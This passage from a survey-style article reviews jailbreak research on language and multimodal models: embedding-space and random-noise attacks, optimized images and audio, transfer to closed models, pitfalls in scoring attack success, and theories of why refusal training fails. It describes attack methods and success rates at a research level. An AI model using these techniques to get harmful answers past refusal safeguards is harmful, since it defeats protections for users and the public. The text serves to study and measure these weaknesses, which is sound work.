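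Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if both classified the answer as harmful. The attack succeeded on 71.7% to 78.7% of the AdvBench requests, depending on the model attacked, and on 37.5% to 50.0% of 320 requests from HarmBench, another test set.

Most answers stayed on topic even though the attack changed the request's own vectors. Both judges called 63.6% of the 3,360 answers harmful, and they disagreed about another 13.9%. Recognizable refusals made up 3.4%. The remaining 19.0% contained no refusal phrase but were harmless, often because they were off topic, empty or repetitive.

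A vector can move far and keep the same nearest token, as the soft tokens trained for mathematics and programming did. But the penalty makes large movements unlikely here, and the successful attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* barely moved the vectors even without one.

### Random noise

An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need an optimizer to choose the changes. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added independent random noise to the embeddings of a request, let the model answer, and repeated this with fresh noise. They computed no gradients and changed no weights, but they picked the amount of noise for each model by testing several levels on a few requests.

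The experiment tested six open models on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. A request counted as broken if at least one answer was unsafe. The baseline ran each unchanged request 20 times. The last column shows the length of the noise vectors relative to the original embeddings.

| Model | Broken without noise, 20 tries | Broken with noise, 20 tries | Most tries any request needed | Relative length of noise |
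|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 16 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 160 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 14 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 8 | 2.20 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 15 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 12 | 2.40 |

The success rate with noise is 100% on every model, but the baseline without it averages 48%. SmolLM3 and Mistral answered nearly everything without noise, so they provide almost no evidence about its effect. In the first three models, noise added 80 to 92 percentage points within the same 20 tries, so repetition alone can't explain the increase.

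The noise was large in at least one model. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the vector it is added to, so noise of relative length *r* gives the noisy vector a cosine of about 1/√(1 + *r*²) with the original. This cosine is 0.93 for Phi-4-mini but only 0.44 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose noisy vectors were far from their tokens by both distance and cosine. Even those vectors probably stayed in their original cells, for the same reason as in the GPT-J example.

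Both findings weaken the idea that attacks succeed because the vectors are far from the tokens. The optimized attack needs to move the vectors very little, and noise got past Phi-4-mini's refusals while leaving its vectors at a cosine of 0.93. The large gap between image vectors and token embeddings may therefore contribute little when an attack through a picture succeeds. Attacks can also succeed without leaving the tokens' exact positions. Li and colleagues tested one that adds ordinary tokens, and it succeeded on 8.5% to 37.5% of the AdvBench requests, according to the same two judges.

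Position may still have some effect. Adding random noise comes close to isolating that effect, because it moves the vectors without adding content, and it clearly weakened refusal in four of the six models. But noise also obscures the request, which could itself cause a model to fail to refuse. As the noise increased, the share of unsafe answers rose to a peak and then fell, while more of the answers turned into nonsense.

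### How to read the success rates

The number of tries can matter as much as the attack. If each try has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give this example and show the effect on a real model. They sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with no attack at all. With one answer to each, none of three scoring methods found a success. With 100 answers to each, the share of requests with at least one success depended on who was scoring:

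| Scoring method | Requests with a success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 50% |
| Reading by hand | about 42% |

The hand-read figure is an informal estimate, but it suggests that this model will eventually answer many of the requests if someone keeps asking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that repeated sampling can raise the success rate of any attack when one success per request is enough.

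Repeated tries can explain much of an attack's apparent effect, as Schwinn and colleagues' work on deleted knowledge shows. They took a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter and asked it 55 questions about the books. Asked directly, it got 3.6% right, compared with 34.5% for the ordinary model. Their best embedding attack raised this to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any step of the attack gave the right answer. But sampling 100 answers to each unchanged question reached 27.8%, after they tuned the randomness of the sampling. The attack did do better per try, at 9.7% compared with 3.6%.

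A fair baseline therefore needs the same requests and the same number of tries, as Dubey and colleagues provided for the first 20. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise pairs each attack's success rate with the rate of unsafe answers to the original requests. Li and colleagues compare their attack only with other attacks, and it could retry a failed request up to three times with a different target. The single-try results from Nguyen and colleagues give a rough idea of the missing baseline. Their judge found that Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to none of the unchanged requests, while Vicuna did so for 24%. A success rate above 70% is thus a large effect for Llama 2 and a smaller one for Vicuna.

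The choice of judge can reverse a result. Li and colleagues reran the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* and scored it in two ways, alongside their own, on the 520 AdvBench requests:

| Model | Added vectors, keyword list | Added vectors, both judges | Altered request, keyword list | Altered request, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8% | 46.2% | 70.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 59.6% | 71.7% |
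| Qwen3-4B | 18.8% | 18.3% | 38.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 18.1% | 88.3% | 75.6% |

Llama-3.2 appears to be the model most vulnerable to added vectors when refusals are identified by keywords, but the least vulnerable according to the judges. Keyword lists can also undercount harmful answers, because they can classify one as a refusal if it mentions that something is illegal or dangerous.

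This may explain why Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests that their attacks never got the base Mistral model to answer, although that model had no refusal training to defeat. All 12 contain the word "illegal" or "legally", so an answer that merely repeated the request could have triggered the keyword list. Twelve of 520 is 2.3%, which matches the gap between 100% and the 97.7% in many of the Mistral results.

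Many answers that aren't refusals are still useless. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) describes three ways embedding attacks fail after a promising start. The model gets stuck repeating itself, it drifts to a harmless topic because an altered vector now resembles a neighboring concept, or it agrees at first and refuses later. Li and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 began by offering instructions for a bomb, then listed flour, water, salt and baking powder. An evaluation that only checks for refusal keywords would count this answer as a successful attack.

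Attacked models in *Soft Prompt Threats* produced text with lower perplexity than usual. That can mean the text was coherent, but repetitive text has low perplexity too, so fluency scores alone can't show that the answers were coherent. Dubey and colleagues checked more directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 sort the answers, with a separate category for nonsense and unrelated ones, and then reading every answer it labeled unsafe. Their standard was still fairly generous, since it accepted partial answers and loops of harmful text. None of these scoring methods checks whether harmful instructions would work.

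### What the attack adds when the weights are open

Someone who can edit a model's weights gains little from an embedding attack, except that it costs somewhat less and needs less data. They can also still fine-tune a model that is protected against the attack, as *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* acknowledges about its own defence.

Vectors found for one model don't carry over directly to another, because each model has its own embedding space. Nobody can type them into a chatbot, either. A text attack found on an open model, by contrast, can sometimes work on a closed one.

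The attack is more useful as a test. Every string of tokens is also a sequence of vectors, so an attacker who can choose any vectors has at least as many options as one limited to text of the same length. Developers can therefore use embedding attacks to estimate the worst that text attacks could do, as *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* does. The estimate holds only if the search is good enough to find the attacks that exist. A model that withstands a weak search may still be vulnerable, and the noise results show that a much simpler method can succeed where more elaborate ones fail.

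The practical risk is greatest where a person can supply vectors but can't change the weights, as on a server that runs an open model and accepts embeddings from its users. The optimized attacks need gradients, which an attacker could compute on their own copy of the model. The random-noise attack needs only the model's public embedding table and permission to send several requests. Neither Dubey and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested such a server, but an operator who relies on the model's own refusals would have good reason to disable embedding inputs.

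## Attacks that arrive through images and sound

An attacker who can only upload a picture or a recording has to find one that the encoder and projector turn into soft tokens that bypass refusal training.

### What an attacker can reach through pixels

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a color picture consists of 338,688 numbers (336 × 336 pixels with three color values each). The model converts it into 576 soft tokens of 4,096 numbers each, or about 2.36 million in total. Most combinations of soft tokens therefore correspond to no picture, so someone who has found vectors that work in an embedding-space attack usually can't make a picture that produces them.

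That still leaves plenty of pictures to choose from. Each color value has 256 levels, which allows about 10^815,000 pictures, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only about 10^2,600 strings of 576 tokens. An attacker with the weights can also search the pictures efficiently. The encoder, projector and language model all respond smoothly to small changes, so the chain rule gives the effect of every pixel on the loss:

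∂*L*/∂pixels = ∂*L*/∂*H* · ∂*H*/∂*Z* · ∂*Z*/∂pixels

Here *Z* is the encoder's output, *H* holds the soft tokens, and *L* is typically the same loss as in an embedding-space attack. The factors, from right to left, describe how the encoder's output responds to the pixels, how the soft tokens respond to that output, and how the loss responds to the soft tokens. Slight changes to all the pixels can add up even though each has almost no effect alone, as with slight changes to the coordinates of an embedding. The same is true of sound, with waveform samples in place of pixels.

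### Optimized images from 2023 to 2026

The first such attacks date from 2023. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) credits Carlini and colleagues with showing that attackers can easily get past the safeguards of models with projectors, because they can adjust an image continuously. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues found that a single image could get a model to answer many different harmful requests, and that Bailey and colleagues generalized the method.

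Optimized images still work on recent open models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, made changes to harmless pictures that were meant to be too small to notice, using the full weights of each model. They tested the pictures on harmful requests from 13 categories, and GPT-6 judged the answers:

| Model | Text alone | Earlier optimization method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
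| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 5.9% | 23.0% | 84.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.0% | 26.2% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.2% | 24.9% | 98.0% |

Adding a picture probably can't explain these increases by itself. In the blank-image tests, a white rectangle made Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B refuse more often, and it lowered InternVL3.5-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by only about six points. Those tests used different requests, but the gap between their results and these increases is large. Results also varied widely around the averages. For requests about malware, the new method succeeded every time on Gemma and only 9.6% of the time on InternVL.

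Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested 21 evenly spaced blends of one pair of successful pictures on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and 12 of them worked. They then optimized a curved path between the same two pictures, and all 21 points on it worked. Successful pictures therefore seem to form continuous regions, at least in this case, so blocking one known picture would leave many similar ones that still work. A single picture optimized without any particular request also got the same model to answer 34 of 40 new requests on average.

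### Sound

Attacks on audio models work the same way. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) starts from a harmless recording and adjusts its waveform, within a fixed limit, to make a chosen response more likely. The limit doesn't guarantee that the recording still sounds normal, so the study checks this separately with measurements and human listeners.

*Now You Hear Me* (2026) combines an existing optimized-audio attack with changes to how a synthetic voice phrases and delivers the request. On GPT-4o Realtime, this raised the attack's success rate on JailbreakBench requests from 87.0% to 96.3%. Success also rose on two other sets of requests and two other models. Tone and phrasing are features of ordinary speech, so this improvement doesn't depend on sounds unlike anything in the model's training data.

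Unoptimized speech may be enough to get around refusal training in some models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which harmful requests often succeeded when delivered as audio. Speech vectors are far from the token embeddings even without optimization, so a high success rate for optimized audio doesn't by itself show how much the optimization contributed.

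### A model that turns pictures into tokens

Chameleon, an open model from Meta, allows a more direct test of whether attacks need unusual vectors. Its encoder turns a picture into 1,024 vectors, but a tokenizer then replaces each one with a discrete token, and the language model looks up that token's embedding as it would for a word. Every vector that enters the language model is therefore a row of the embedding table. Meta trained Chameleon on pictures and text together from the start and gave it safety training.

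The tokenizer makes pictures hard to optimize. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves all 1,024 tokens the same, so the gradient is no help in the search. Rando and colleagues therefore trained small networks to replace the tokenizer during the search. One network outputs vectors directly and can produce vectors that match no token. The other outputs a probability for each token, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, which usually matches no single row of the embedding table.

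They optimized a separate picture for each of 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They then tested the pictures on Chameleon-7B, first with the shortcut still in place and then with the real tokenizer:

| Attack | Success with the shortcut | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made with the direct shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Pictures made with the probability shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |

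Without an attack, Chameleon gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the requests. A text attack that added 20 optimized tokens to each request succeeded on 63.8%.

The paper's headline figure of 72.5% comes from a different test, in which a single picture was optimized on other requests and then tried on all 80. That picture was made with the direct shortcut, and pictures made that way failed completely with the real tokenizer. The 72.5% is therefore not evidence about inputs made only of known tokens. The relevant figure is 47.5%, which is still 45 points above the rate without an attack.

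This result is strong evidence against the strictest form of the causal claim, because an image attack can succeed even when every vector is on the token manifold. The 47.5% came from the best of several versions of the probability shortcut (the others reached 0% to 36%), and a search designed around the real tokenizer might do better.

The drop from 71.3% to 47.5% could overstate how much of the attack depended on position. The search optimized each picture for the shortcut, which only approximates the tokenizer, and any mismatch between the two would reduce success even if position had no effect on refusal. The same problem applies to the drop from 70.0% to zero, though that drop does show that those pictures relied on details that the tokenizer discards.

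Another possibility is that refusal training didn't cover the combination of tokens. Each of the 1,024 tokens is familiar, but an optimized picture can arrange them in a way that no photograph would. The weakness would then come from unfamiliar sequences rather than unfamiliar vectors, as with a strange string of ordinary words. One result from Rando and colleagues counts against this explanation. Their optimized pictures had slightly lower average perplexity per token than ordinary pictures, while the text attack raised perplexity. The model therefore didn't assign the picture sequences especially low probability overall. However, a low average doesn't rule out a repetitive pattern or a few very unusual stretches, so the explanation could still be correct.

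The comparison with text suggests that continuous inputs mainly make the search easier. Finding a successful picture took about a third as much computation as finding a successful string of text, even though the picture had about 50 times as many tokens to adjust. But once the real tokenizer was restored, the pictures succeeded less often than the text.

### Pictures with a harmful meaning

Other attacks use pictures that a person could understand. The simplest kind writes the harmful request in the picture and relies on the model's ability to read. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) develops this approach further. Azulay and colleagues instead hid the harmful part of a request in a code of symbols, in a scene or a printed title with the key item replaced, or in a visual riddle.

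They also built a text version of each attack, which makes the study unusually informative about what the picture adds. The requests came from HarmBench. Three models voted on whether each answer fully complied, and two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also targets of the attacks. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of several tries, with the picture version first and the text version second:

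| Model | Symbol code | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% / 10.7% | 4.1% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 8.1% | 13.8% / 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% / 5.7% | 11.5% / 16.9% | 14.4% / 16.9% | 13.2% / 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% / 89.3% | 52.0% / 58.8% | 32.8% / 58.8% | 52.2% / 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% / 15.1% | 45.6% / 19.0% | 48.6% / 19.0% | 6.3% / – |
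| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% / 84.9% | 41.1% / 39.0% | 58.1% / 39.0% | 38.4% / 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% / 86.8% | 35.6% / 29.5% | 51.5% / 29.5% | 29.6% / 51.6% |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful intent in pictures. The symbol code results support this for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the results of the two replacement attacks support it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the picture version did better than the text version in only 11 of the 23 comparisons, so much of the weakness seems to come from the disguise, which works in both text and pictures. The picture versions of the riddles did worse partly because models misunderstood them more often, so models that are better at interpreting pictures could be easier to attack this way.

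None of these pictures relies on unusual vectors. Their soft tokens may well be far from every token embedding, but so are those of a harmless picture in the same style. Distance therefore can't explain why one gets a harmful answer and the other doesn't. In early tests, Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to work out the meaning of the pictures without refusing. Words for the hidden dangerous object were prominent in some of the model's layers, but the refusal signal in the later layers was much weaker than for an openly harmful picture.

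Attacks that render a request as text in an image have become less reliable. When Azulay and colleagues tested FigStep, a well-known attack of this kind, it succeeded within five tries on 45.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.8% of those to GPT-5.2.

### Whether a picture made for one model works on another

Outsiders can't compute gradients for a closed model such as GPT-5.6, so an attacker who wants to use an optimized image has to make it on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the closed one.

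Early evidence suggested that an image optimized to jailbreak one model usually wouldn't work on another. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image optimized against one model always worked on that model, for many different requests, but hardly ever on another, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. Images optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

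Pictures did transfer between models that were nearly copies of each other. On three models that differed from the attacked one only in having some extra training data, the picture raised a score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was 87.5%. The effect faded as a model trained for longer. Pictures optimized against eight models closely related to a target transferred nearly completely, except to a target whose training had an additional first stage for the projector.

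When an image attack fails to transfer to a second model, that model still converts the picture into soft tokens, and there is no reason to expect these to be closer to the token embeddings than those of other pictures. If being off the token manifold were enough to defeat refusal, the attack should have worked on the second model too, so it must depend on more specific properties of the vectors.

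*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose two models give the same output for every input, but the second represents everything in rotated coordinates. A change to the input data then affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a vector *δ* to the internal representation, the effect on the first model is *w* · *δ*, where *w* is the direction that determines the output, and the effect on the second is *w* · (*Qδ*), where *Q* is the rotation. If *δ* is the best attack on the first model and *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√*H*. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and the attack is as likely to move the second model's output away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

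The researchers argue that text is a form of data that vision-language models share, while a picture acts more like a change to a model's internal representation, because each projector encodes pictures in its own way. In their measurements, no two models had similar soft tokens for the same pictures. Optimized text did transfer between vision-language models, in some cases with 100% success. Directly optimized soft tokens didn't transfer between independently developed language models, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model, whose internal states had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. The theory fits the 2024 results well, although the researchers note that real models differ by more than a rotation.

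Chameleon fits this pattern less well. It turns pictures into tokens, yet Rando and colleagues found that image attacks on the smaller Chameleon model didn't transfer to Chameleon-30B, where the success rate stayed at 0%. The attacks barely transferred to a LLaVA model, where the rate rose from 8.8% to 10.0%, while a text attack reached 41.3% on the same model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two Chameleon models also represent pictures differently, but they didn't test this.

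In 2026, several groups got optimized pictures to transfer between models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimized one picture on Qwen2-VL-7B so that it would still work after being moved, rotated or resized, and they also penalized fine pixel noise. On four other open models, the attack's wording alone succeeded 40.8% of the time on average, and adding the picture raised that to 71.8%. Under these constraints the picture developed shapes that resemble letters, whereas a picture optimized without them looked like noise and transferred poorly. The researchers suspect that many models recognize the shapes because they have learned to read. If so, the picture transfers because different models interpret something in it the same way, making it more like an attack with a readable meaning.

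Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, optimized pictures against up to three older open models at once and also scrambled the word order of the request. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made their pictures on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, guided by small classifiers that predict how the target will respond. All three studies tested closed models, but they compared their results with different baselines:

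| Study | Closed model | Baseline | Success at baseline | Success with optimized picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano | no attack | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | no attack | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | no attack | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Lan and colleagues | GPT-4o | same attack, picture not optimized | 44.8% | 69.7% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | same attack, picture not optimized | 42.9% | 70.7% |
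| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | same attack, picture not optimized | 40.4% | 67.0% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | rendered text (FigStep) | 17.3% | 41.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | rendered text (FigStep) | 19.7% | 47.1% |

*Mosaic* gives the clearest estimate of what the optimized picture adds, about 25 to 28 points. Its totals are less informative, because the attack could revise its input many times for each request, and GPT-4o both guided the search and judged the final answers. The attack in the study by Cui and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests, so the picture may account for only part of the 10 to 14 points. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lack a text-only baseline.

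Baseline rates of harmful answers, measured with no attack, can also differ widely on the same requests. Cui and colleagues found that five open models gave harmful answers to an average of 35% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the same set, and their three models gave harmful answers about 5% of the time. The models and judges were different, so the success rates in the table can't be compared across studies.

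Attacks that don't use gradients can also transfer between models, but their success depends heavily on the target. *TreeTeaming* (2026) automatically searches for combinations of pictures and text that work as attacks. The attacks it found for GPT-4o worked on two open models about 98% of the time, but the ones it found for the open models worked on GPT-4o only 18.8% and 29.4% of the time.

Optimized pictures are therefore a real risk for closed models, though an attacker usually needs more than a single upload. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had to train their classifiers on the target's responses to earlier attacks, and *Mosaic* repeatedly checks the target's answers during its search. A provider can watch for this kind of activity. When Cui and colleagues tested closed models, they left out the most harmful requests, partly to reduce the chance that the providers would block them.

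## Competing explanations of why refusal fails on these inputs

High attack success rates show that refusal can fail on pictures, sound and directly supplied vectors, but the same result often fits several explanations. Four recur in the research, and they differ on whether it matters where the vectors lie.

### Refusal training that covered only text

The simplest explanation is that refusal training doesn't cover these inputs. On this account, a model learns to refuse from a finite set of examples, mostly text, and training determines its behavior only on inputs that resemble those examples. Refusal training therefore doesn't determine how the model responds to very different vectors. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to unusual text prompts, since the examples are finite and the possible inputs are effectively unlimited.

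If training on text had no influence on how a model responds to other vectors, the model wouldn't understand them either, and its output would be nonsense. To give a harmful answer, a model has to extract the request from its input, connect it with what it knows and write coherent text. The explanation therefore needs the further premise that understanding extends to these inputs but refusal doesn't. This is easy to accept when a blank picture accompanies a written request, because the request still consists of token embeddings. It is harder to accept when the request is inside the picture or recording, because the model then has to read it from soft tokens.

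An experiment with coded text shows why it matters whether a model understands its input, and that refusal can lag behind understanding. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests in an invented code. At first, Llama-3-8B solved none of the coded test questions and gave no harmful answers to coded harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on harmless coded examples. After that, it solved 64.3% of coded school maths problems, close to its 67.0% on the plain versions, but it also gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the coded harmful requests.

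They then added examples of refusals to the training data, either in plain text or in the code:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, coded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coded examples | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| With refusals added in plain text | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| With the same refusals added in code | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, since refusal examples should help with the type of input they contain and do little for other types. The low rate on plain requests also shows that fine-tuning hadn't simply erased the model's refusals. But a coded request is still text, so every vector in it is a token embedding. A lack of coverage can evidently defeat refusal on the token manifold, and the experiment can't show whether distance from the tokens makes refusal fail more often.

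Early results with pictures look similar. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared 20,531 harmful pictures with captions that meant the same thing. The vision-language models resisted harmful text about as well as the language models inside them, but showed little resistance to the pictures.

Refusal failures don't always depend on the type of input. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines requests to locate something in a picture, which a model answers with coordinates. Training a model to refuse harmful questions about pictures left its refusal of harmful location requests almost unchanged. Both kinds of request come with pictures, so the position of the image vectors can't easily explain the failure. Training on refusals of location requests carried over to questions, but the model then scored 55.0% on MOSSBench,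 a test of excessive refusal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also found large differences in refusal rates between pictures. They showed ten models pictures with the same neutral request about the activity shown. On average, the models refused 65% of the time when the picture showed a harmful scene and 88% when it contained harmful text, and all ten refused the text more often. Both kinds of picture enter a model as soft tokens from the same encoder, so distance from the token embeddings probably doesn't explain the difference. The text may have revealed the harm more clearly, or reading it may have activated what the models had learned from written requests.

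The strict version of the coverage explanation also conflicts with evidence that refusal directions found in text still affect refusal when the input is a picture. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) computed such directions for three recent vision-language models and increased each model's activations along them. In most layers, this raised refusal more for harmful pictures than for harmless ones. It also made the models refuse many harmless pictures, reaching 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma-3-4B.

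They traced the problem to a component that all pictures share and that lies partly along the refusal direction. They estimated this component from images of random colors and subtracted it. The states for harmful pictures then moved towards those for refused text, and the states for harmless pictures moved towards those for accepted text. At least in these models, what the network learned about refusal from text is present for pictures too, but offset. An offset can also explain why a blank picture makes some models stricter, as Zhang and colleagues found, whereas a lack of coverage would not explain the extra refusals.

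### Broad reading, narrow refusal

A related explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more data, and more varied data, so a model may learn to understand harmful requests in a form that safety training never taught it to refuse. The paper's main example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models at the time, could follow requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English.

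This explains where the understanding comes from, a premise the coverage explanation lacks. It applies whatever the order of the training stages. LLaVA's language model was given pictures only after its refusal training, and the same kind of mismatch resulted.

If the mismatch is responsible, harmful answers should be most common when an input is unusual enough to weaken refusal but still easy to read. Suppose a model understands every harmful picture and refuses 80% of them, so it answers 20%. A mild distortion lowers refusal to 50% and leaves 95% of the pictures readable. If the two effects are independent, the model now gives harmful answers to 47.5% of the pictures (0.5 × 0.95). A strong distortion lowers refusal to 40% but leaves only 40% of the pictures readable, so harmful answers fall to 24% (0.6 × 0.4).

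Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why does weak-OOD help?*, found such a peak and named it "weak-OOD", where OOD stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. They cut harmful pictures into pieces, shuffled the pieces and sent the results to three closed models. In a separate experiment, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether the content was harmful and also measured how often it refused:

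| Shuffling | Harmful answers, GPT-4o | Harmful answers, GPT-4.1 | Harmful answers, Doubao-1.6 | GPT-4o-mini recognizes harm | GPT-4o-mini refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 38.8% | 84.1% |
| Mildest | 60.5% | 64.0% | 62.0% | 37.6% | 73.5% |
| Moderate | 55.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 68.0% |
| Strong | 43.5% | 51.0% | 47.5% | 35.9% | 65.5% |
| Strongest | 38.0% | 42.5% | 43.5% | 34.0% | 63.1% |

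The mildest shuffling lowered refusal by more than ten points and hardly affected recognition. Two other distortions also had their greatest effect at intermediate strength. When the researchers added unrelated pictures, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 25.5% to 39.5% and then fell to 29.5%. When they blended the harmful picture with another, the rate rose from 14.5% to 26.5% and then fell to 15.0%.

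In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, more distortion didn't consistently move the internal states further from the region associated with refusal either. In the layers examined, the mildest shuffling moved them furthest, and the next level moved them least. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal weakens steadily as a picture becomes less familiar. But Zhou and colleagues read these distances from a two-dimensional projection, which may leave out much of the difference.

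The measure of recognition is also weak. GPT-4o-mini called only 38.8% of the unshuffled inputs harmful but refused 84.1% of them, so it must often have refused for reasons that the harm question didn't capture. The contrast between the drops in recognition and refusal is smaller in relative terms. Between no shuffling and the strongest shuffling, recognition fell by about 12% of its starting value and refusal by 25%.

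A peak in attack success at moderate distortion shows that the model has to understand the request, but it doesn't show that differences between training stages caused refusal to fail. Random noise in the embeddings also produced a peak, and almost any cause of weaker refusal would do so if stronger distortion also made the input unreadable. Zhou and colleagues argue that a successful distortion keeps the input close to the pretraining data but moves it far from the refusal examples. Outsiders can't check this for closed models because the training data are secret.

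The coded-text experiment comes closer to a direct test, because the researchers controlled both the training in reading and the training in refusal. They also damaged the code by deleting some of its symbols. They used a version of Llama-3-8B that had also seen harmful coded examples in training, so only the trend is informative:

| Share of symbols deleted | Mathematics problems solved | Harmful answers |
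|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

There was no peak this time, as the mismatch explanation would predict. The code had already put the requests outside what the refusal training covered, so damaging them further could only make them harder to read.

At the highest level of symbol insertion, the model solved no mathematics problems but still gave harmful answers to 36.0% of harmful requests. At a slightly lower level, people judged 44% of the answers to harmful requests and 40% of the answers to matching harmless requests to be at least partly relevant. The model apparently kept the gist of the requests but lost the details it needed for exact answers. A fall in test scores therefore doesn't prove that a distorted request has become harmless.

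### Directions that lead out of refusal

The coverage and mismatch explanations concern what was in the training data, whereas Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, examine how a trained model responds to small changes around a harmful input. They assume that refusal should depend only on whether the model interprets the request as harmful. If a small change doesn't alter that interpretation but moves the model towards answering, an attacker can accumulate such changes until the model stops refusing. They call these changes refusal-escape directions.

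To define them, let *X* be the table of input vectors. Choose a direction in the model's final state that separates answering from refusing. The gradient *g*(*X*) measures how much a tiny change in each input number moves the final state towards answering. Let *U*(*X*) be the set of input directions that affect the model's interpretation of the request as harmful, and let *P* keep only the part of a vector that lies in *U*(*X*). The escape direction is what remains of the gradient without that part:

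*R*(*X*) = *g*(*X*) − *P* *g*(*X*)

Suppose the input has only two numbers, *g* is (3, 4), and the interpretation of the request depends only on the first number. Then *R* is (0, 4). Raising the second number by 0.1 moves the model 0.4 units towards answering and leaves the interpretation unchanged. If *g* were (3, 0), *R* would be zero, and a small change could move the model towards answering only by affecting whether the request seems harmful.

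Chen and colleagues then trace *R* back through the network and show that it is an exact sum of contributions from different operations. One contribution arises at the end, where the direction that separates answering from refusing doesn't fully match the effects of the harmful interpretation, which leaves a route to answering that bypasses the interpretation. The others arise earlier, in attention, the small networks, the rescaling of the internal state and the additions that combine each layer's output with that state. They occur when changes unrelated to the interpretation alter the interpretation's influence on refusal.

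The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that, near a harmful input, the model's interpretation depends to a first approximation on a limited set of directions, which can differ between inputs. The second is that the quantities involved are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, throughout a connected region containing both harmful and harmless inputs. Two analytic functions that agree on even a small open part of such a region agree on all of it.

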